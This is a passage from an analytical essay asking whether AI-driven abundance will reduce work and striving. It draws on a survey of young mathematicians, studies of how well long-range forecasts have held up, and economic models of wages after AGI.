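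All these workers still live on their pay, so their hours are a weak test of the forecasts. So far AI has mostly raised what an hour of work can produce, so the people using it are like the student who is offered a better-paid summer job. Musk is describing something closer to the student who gets the money as a gift. The same technology could lengthen the working week while people's labour is still needed and later make that labour unnecessary, so long hours in 2026 are very little evidence about whether people will work in 2036. They do count against the more modest hope that the time AI saves will automatically become leisure while people still have jobs.

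### Would people stay if AI did the interesting part?

Surveys often ask whether AI will take people's jobs, but much less often what people would do if it did. Anthropic asked a related question in December 2025, when it used Claude to interview about 81,000 of its users about what they hoped AI would do for them. The most common hope, held by about a fifth, was to do better at their work. About one in nine mainly wanted more free time. These people had chosen to use an AI product and to be interviewed by it, so they are hardly typical.

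Mathematicians are more revealing, because AI can already do much of what they regard as the heart of their job. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Almost all answered before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October. The questionnaire spread through colleagues and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff call it an informal temperature check.

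About 70 percent said the chance that they would stay in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9 percent said it had risen. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, Romero (2026) reads from the survey's charts that 77 percent felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10 percent felt more motivated. Of those who used AI for research, 55 percent disliked doing so. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said they would be "very unhappy" and six said they would be "very happy".

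Fear of unemployment could explain much of this, since 76 percent of respondents thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between paying $2,000 for a professor's AI use and $40,000 for a postdoc. The survey results can't distinguish fear of losing a career from fear of losing a reason to do mathematics.

An MIT mathematics department survey asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if the main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning everything that helps the community understand a proof after it has been formally checked, such as giving talks and writing survey articles. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, reports that more than half would rather leave. Some of them may have doubted that anyone would pay for such work. Even so, the result is surprising, because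 respondents ranked understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty above solving problems as reasons for doing mathematics, and AI seems to threaten those two reasons least.

The written answers suggest that this is because, for many respondents, understanding comes from working a problem out themselves. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops, which people can cross safely without touching the rock of the valley. Another had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to see the solutions, but missed the struggle. A few did not mind skipping that work. One wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Amodei probably has people like this in mind.

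Romero thinks the games and strolls that Amodei seems to suggest may not be enough for people who have spent years preparing for intellectual work. Chess players lose little when a computer plays better, because the point is to play against other people. But a research mathematician often wants to find something nobody knew, which is impossible if an AI has already found it. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger for pastimes than for work whose value lies in the result.

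Plentiful proofs have not made mathematicians compete less, either. Of the respondents who used a paid subscription, 62 percent paid for it themselves, and DeepTech reports that about 17 percent of the whole sample spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Several respondents said they had grown reluctant to discuss unfinished work. One described a visiting student who heard about a lab's open problem and then sent the lab's leader an AI-generated proof. Another wrote that nobody could safely list open problems at the end of a paper any more.

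Mathematicians are now discussing what should earn them status instead. Moritz Kassmann, a German mathematician quoted by DeepTech, says that until the end of August 2026 the main measure for jobs and promotion was who had proved a theorem first. He wants the field to give more weight to clear explanation, building a community and opening new directions. Shing-Tung Yau, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, expects taste in choosing problems to become the ability that machines cannot replace. One survey respondent hoped the change would end the pressure to "publish or perish". But young mathematicians would still compete for the same few permanent posts under a new measure.

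## How far does the past record apply to a world transformed by AI?

The simplest reply to the AI executives is that people have predicted a change in human wants for two centuries and it has not come. This argument judges the new forecast by how similar past forecasts, its reference class, turned out. Its weight depends on how many of those forecasts were genuinely tested, and on whether the conditions that made the earlier forecasts fail would still hold if machines did most of the work.

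### Forecasting decades ahead

Researchers know little about how well people make long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy searched for old ones to learn from, and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that they had taught him very little. Many were too vague to check. One from 1964 said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which is true if wide access means thousands of people and false if it means billions. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Hardly anyone had recorded what a naive guess would have been at the time, so Muehlhauser could not tell a clever forecast from an easy one. He also noticed that people who believe in long-range forecasting cite a few successes, while people who think it hopeless cite a few failures. Citing only the failed prediction of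 a fifteen-hour week against Musk is selective in the same way.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has better evidence, because he collected forecasts before the outcomes were known. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and non-specialists which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons over the next five, ten and twenty-five years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, once all the forecasts had come due. On their scale a perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Specialists in nuclear weapons averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two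 and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give them a fair chance. Still, the results suggest that long-range forecasting is possible on some questions, and that knowing a subject well does not always help. Nobody has run a similar study on human values.

### A hundred inventions and one change of heart

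Kahn and Wiener made forecasts about both technology and values in 1967, which gives us the nearest thing to a fair comparison between the two. They listed a hundred inventions that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale, and about 45 percent passed. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging were rated near the bottom.

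Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 percent of the items. Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that they were hugely overconfident. He admits that this is a matter of interpretation, since they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, and no other field did better than about half. Albright's explanation is that in 1967 anyone could already see computing getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters only had to assume that it would continue. The 30-point gap is large enough to take seriously, even though one of the nine fields he sorted the list into was bound to come out on top.

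No panel has scored Kahn and Wiener's forecast that values oriented to work and achievement would erode, and the evidence on it is mixed. West Europeans moved roughly as they expected for about thirty years, American students moved the opposite way on money, and the American working week hardly changed. Kahn and Wiener had no steady trend to extend, since the yearly survey of new American students had begun only in 1966. Working hours had a long record, and the people who extended it, such as the National Commission, came closest to being right.

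Fred Iklé, a strategist writing in the same issue of Daedalus, explained why the two kinds of forecast differ. He argued that a useful forecast has to predict both the facts and what people will think of them. A chemist inventing a perfume can predict a new compound's boiling point quite well but has almost no idea how it will smell. A weather forecaster asked in advance about a trip to Paris in July has the opposite problem, because everybody knows which temperatures are comfortable but nobody knows what the temperature will be. Iklé thought that committees on technological change were bad at both kinds of prediction.

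Someone who has been right about AI's abilities may well be right about them again, because those abilities depend partly on computing power and cost, which have followed fairly steady trends. But that record is little reason to trust the same person's predictions about what people will want in 2040.

### Ten failures or two?

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of success from past results when nothing else is known. If every success rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at first, and a kind of forecast then succeeds *s* times in *n* tries, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). This is the success rate after adding one extra success and one extra failure to the record. The next forecast has a 1 in 4 chance of succeeding after two failures in a row, and a 1 in 12 chance, or about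 8 percent, after ten.

A sceptic has to decide how many failures there have been, and the number of people whose predictions failed is a poor guide. Laplace's rule assumes that each case is a separate test, but people who made the same prediction provide only one test between them, just as one race settles ten bets on the same horse.

Many of the forecasts from the 1960s amounted to the same prediction. The Triple Revolution committee shared a post-office box with the centre for which Donald Michael wrote, and Daniel Bell sat on the National Commission and chaired Kahn and Wiener's group. Journalists then quoted the same small circle. Most of these forecasts also faced the same test when the American working week stopped shrinking around 1970. Keynes wrote decades earlier, but people cite largely the same long hours as evidence against him.

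The utopian writers' forecasts are less useful as evidence than their fame suggests. They remain untested, because no country has had both plenty and the other changes the writers required.

For working hours, a reasonable count might be two to four independent failures. The forecasts of Keynes's generation and those of the 1960s make two, and the divergence between Europe and America after 1970 could add one or two more. That gives the next such forecast between a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 4 chance of coming true. For motives, the count is lower and less clear. Keynes's moral forecast is not due yet, and Kahn and Wiener's was half right in Europe. Counting Inglehart's 1971 forecast as a success alongside two failures gives a chance of 2 in 5.

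These figures should not encourage the AI forecasters much, because Laplace's rule gives even odds to any untested claim, however wild. Hardly anyone would give even odds to the claim that money will be irrelevant by 2036. When the record is short, the count of past successes and failures is weak evidence, and a forecast has to rest on reasons for thinking that wants will or won't change.

Memory might also distort the count. Bell complained in 1967 that people forget the predicted gadgets that never appear, such as a newspaper that was supposed to come out of the television set. He added that the startling claims that do come true soon turn into "prosaic facts". If he was right, people overlook both the failed predictions and the successful ones.

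Forecasts about work seem to have been remembered differently. The famous ones are striking and mostly wrong, such as the 22-hour week that Kreps herself thought unlikely. Few people remember her nearly accurate forecast of a 37½-hour week, or Gilbert Burck's warning that everyone would have to go on working hard. Including these makes forecasters look better overall, but it doesn't support the claim that abundance transforms people, because the forgotten successes were predictions of slow change.

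### Reasons to expect the same again

Growth cannot satisfy relative needs, because machines cannot put everyone ahead of everyone else, however productive they become. Nor can it give everyone more of the things that are in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes such things in one version of its economic model of AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do every task a human can. In that version, the owners of land or minerals receive a constant share of everything the economy produces. If output grows eightfold while the amount of land stays the same, the income from each plot also grows eightfold. A house by the sea would therefore be no easier to afford for someone whose income had only kept up with the average.

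The argument that people will keep working long hours to get ahead of others does not depend on how fast the economy grows, so it applies to a world transformed by AI better than any past trend does. Bostrom replies that extra hours would no longer get anyone ahead once machines did every job better and more cheaply. People might still try to get ahead through investments, politics or an audience. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect competition to continue, but a weak reason to expect long working hours.

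Forecasters also tend to describe a future full of people like themselves. Iklé proposed studying old predictions the way historians study old histories, as evidence about the people who wrote them. Nostradamus predicted plagues, monsters and quarrels between local dynasties, and Bellamy's Boston ran on the socialist ideals of the 1880s. Iklé made the same point about his own colleagues, whose agenda for the year 2000 was almost identical to the programme President Johnson had announced a year before they met. Predictions about life without toil, old and recent, show the same habit. Wilde imagined cultivated leisure, Kahn and Wiener imagined chess and languages, and Amodei imagines people swimming and playing video games, as he does himself.

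But a forecast can reflect the forecaster's tastes and still be right. Those tastes are a better reason to doubt the details, such as the chess, than to doubt that people would spend their time differently. The objection also applies to those who expect striving to go on for ever, many of whom are executives and professors who work extremely hard and like it. Iklé also warned against "prophylactic pessimism", or predicting the opposite of what one hopes in order to avoid disappointment.

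### What if wages fall?

The most serious argument against relying on the record is that advanced AI could break the link between growth and wages. In the past century growth raised wages, so people gave up more income for each hour they took off work.

Korinek and Suh treat all work as a collection of small tasks, some much harder to automate than others. Output needs all the tasks, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and machines that can do as much work as another 300 people. If machines can do 60 of the tasks, each of those gets the work of 5 people, while the other 40 get only 2.5 workers each. In this case human work is the bottleneck, so it earns more than the same amount of machine work.

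If machines then become able to do 20 more tasks, there are only 3.75 machines per task, while the 100 people have 20 tasks left that only humans can do, or 5 people per task. That is more people than those tasks need, so some have to go back to work that machines also do, and everybody's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. With these numbers, the tipping point comes when machines can do 75 tasks, so wages can collapse while a quarter of all tasks still need a human. If the number of machines later tripled, people would be scarce again and wages would recover.

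Korinek and Suh modeled four versions of this race between automation and investment in machines. When automation continued at roughly its historical pace, output grew by about 2 percent a year and wages rose with it. When machines learned every task within 20 years, wages rose slightly, then collapsed, and output eventually grew by 18 percent a year. When machines learned every task within 5 years, wages collapsed after about 3 years. In the last version, a burst of automation was followed by a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapsed but began to grow again after about nine years. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that wages can fall even if machines never learn everything, provided that automation is fast enough.

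If AI lowered wages, people would give up less money by taking an hour off, so the substitution effect, which favours work when wages rise, would favour leisure. If people also received a share of the growing output, they would be richer, and the income effect would push them towards leisure too. The twentieth century has no large-scale example of both effects pushing that way together. If people received no share, they would be poor in a very rich economy, and many would be out of work involuntarily.

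Korinek and Suh do not model that misery directly, because their economy has a single representative household that owns all the machines and always works, whatever the wage. Unemployment is therefore an inference beyond their model, but a plausible one, since few people are willing or able to live on very low pay and many countries have minimum wages.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about pay. He assumes that computers could in principle do any job, but that computing power remains limited and has other uses. If the computing needed to replace a bookkeeper could otherwise produce $80,000 worth of goods a year, the bookkeeper can earn up to $80,000, because above that an employer would do better to use the computers. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI, but to stop growing with the economy. If output per person rose from $90,000 to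 $9 million while the bookkeeper's pay stayed at $80,000, that pay would fall from about 89 percent of output per person to less than 1 percent. Nearly all income would go to the owners of computing power.

Restrepo does not forecast general idleness either. Machines would take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. Some other work, perhaps in crafts, hospitality, design or the courts, might stay with people because automating it would waste computing power. As Fortune (2026) put it, much of what people do for a living may not be important enough to replace. People could keep their jobs while knowing that leaving them would barely affect growth.

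If AI stopped some people's wages from rising, the pay they lose by taking an hour off would stop rising too, while their income from other sources could keep growing. Studies of lottery winners are therefore a better guide to how they would behave than the century of rising wages.

How far the past record applies depends on whether humans will run out of tasks that are hard to automate, which nobody can yet check. Korinek and Suh find that if the supply of very difficult tasks never runs short, wages may rise for ever, and the past remains a good guide. They also find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough work for people, such as judging or the priesthood, which they call "nostalgic jobs". But when their model includes scarce land and minerals, wages peak after about ten years, even at the historical pace of automation.

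The Triple Revolution committee expected much the same in 1964, but its mistake about the economy of that year is weak evidence about machines that can do much of a mathematician's job. Better evidence on whether the past record applies comes from people who already live without needing to earn. Most big lottery winners who had jobs kept them, and Gulf citizens have gone on borrowing and competing. The argument from wages therefore undermines the evidence from working hours much more than it undermines the evidence about status.

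### Growth beyond anything in the data

At 18 percent a year, output doubles about every four years and becomes eight times as large in under thirteen years. No country has sustained growth close to that rate for long. Economists also disagree about the limit. In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, machines automate enough research that output becomes infinite in a finite time, while in Restrepo's model growth eventually only keeps pace with computing power.

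Growth on this scale could give Keynes's prediction its first proper test. Bain and Bongiorno found that $10 million would be enough for most people in most of the countries they surveyed. A typical American household would reach the income that sum provides in about eighty years at 2 percent growth, or in about ten years at 18 percent if the gains reached everyone equally. People who have never come near the limit of their wants may behave differently once they pass it.

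But if Inglehart was right, fast growth would not make people's values change any faster, because values change mainly as one generation replaces another, which takes decades. A 40-year-old could be eight times richer at 53 and still have the habits of someone who grew up worrying about rent. Zilibotti's idea that people have to learn to enjoy leisure implies a similar delay. After an explosion in output, very rich people might therefore go on striving much as before for a generation or more, and their behavior after ten years would not refute Keynes.

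New goods are the other complication. The people in Bain and Bongiorno's study imagined an ideal life made of things that exist now. If AI speeds up invention as well as production, people might soon want treatments or experiences that nobody can name yet.

### Machines that change what people want

All the older forecasts assumed that abundance would change people indirectly, by removing the need to earn. AI could also change their wants directly. Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred inventions already included more reliable propaganda, new drugs to control mood and personality, and "programmed dreams". AI adds a machine that can hold a private conversation with each of a billion people.

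There is good evidence that conversations with chatbots can change minds. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that about 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory became roughly 20 percent less confident in it after a short exchange with a chatbot, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But the study tested beliefs about facts, which evidence can correct, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can make an ambitious person stop caring about rank.

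AI might change what people want more through companionship than through argument. People want money partly for the esteem it brings, and if a machine's admiration felt as good as a colleague's, everyone could have plenty of esteem. Economic growth could then meet a need that now depends on a person's standing relative to others. Altman doubts that people will ever care much what machines think. In a four-week trial with nearly a thousand people in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and spent less time with other people, but lonely people may have used it more.

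It is also far from clear whether AI's influence would lead people to want more or less. Whoever pays for an AI system will have some say in what it encourages, and a company that earns money from advertising or sales has little reason to make its users content with what they have. Galbraith thought firms were already using television to make people want more. The possibility that AI will directly influence what people want therefore weakens any forecast based on the past, including the forecast that avarice will fade.

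In 1967, Iklé pointed out that if we let the predicted tastes of future people guide us, we would want to move into the "tranquilized happiness" of Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, since the people there are content. Similarly, if AI companies shaped what people wanted, people's reports that they were satisfied would be weak evidence that the change had been good.

### Human goals have not stood still

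People's wants could still change a great deal, even though these forecasts failed. If Laplace's rule gives the next forecast of fading avarice a 1 in 12 chance of coming true, the remaining 11 in 12 covers changes in the opposite direction and changes nobody has thought of, as well as no change at all. The share of American students who wanted to be very well off roughly doubled in fifty years, a large change in goals that no utopian predicted. Attitudes to marriage, race and the role of women changed even more.

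People who forecast no change tend to look right at first and can feel vindicated for years, because their errors accumulate slowly. Always predicting no change would have been correct on 37 of the 42 twenty-five-year nuclear questions that Tetlock and colleagues scored, and on 31 of the 40 about borders.

Iklé thought it was safe to assume constant values for some purposes. People in 2000 would dislike toothache as much as people in 1967, so a planner could work out how many dentists to train. For larger questions, he thought the assumption could badly mislead. When nearly everyone expected the next decades to be about outer space, he wondered whether by 2000 people would give a space mission about as much attention as a new dam in Oklahoma, which turned out to be close to the truth.

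People who imagine future machines in present-day families make the assumption that Iklé warned against. Bell gave an example in his introduction to the same issue. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had told the Women's National Democratic Club that by 2000 housewives would probably have a robot maid. The robot had not arrived by 2000, and most American wives had paid jobs by then.
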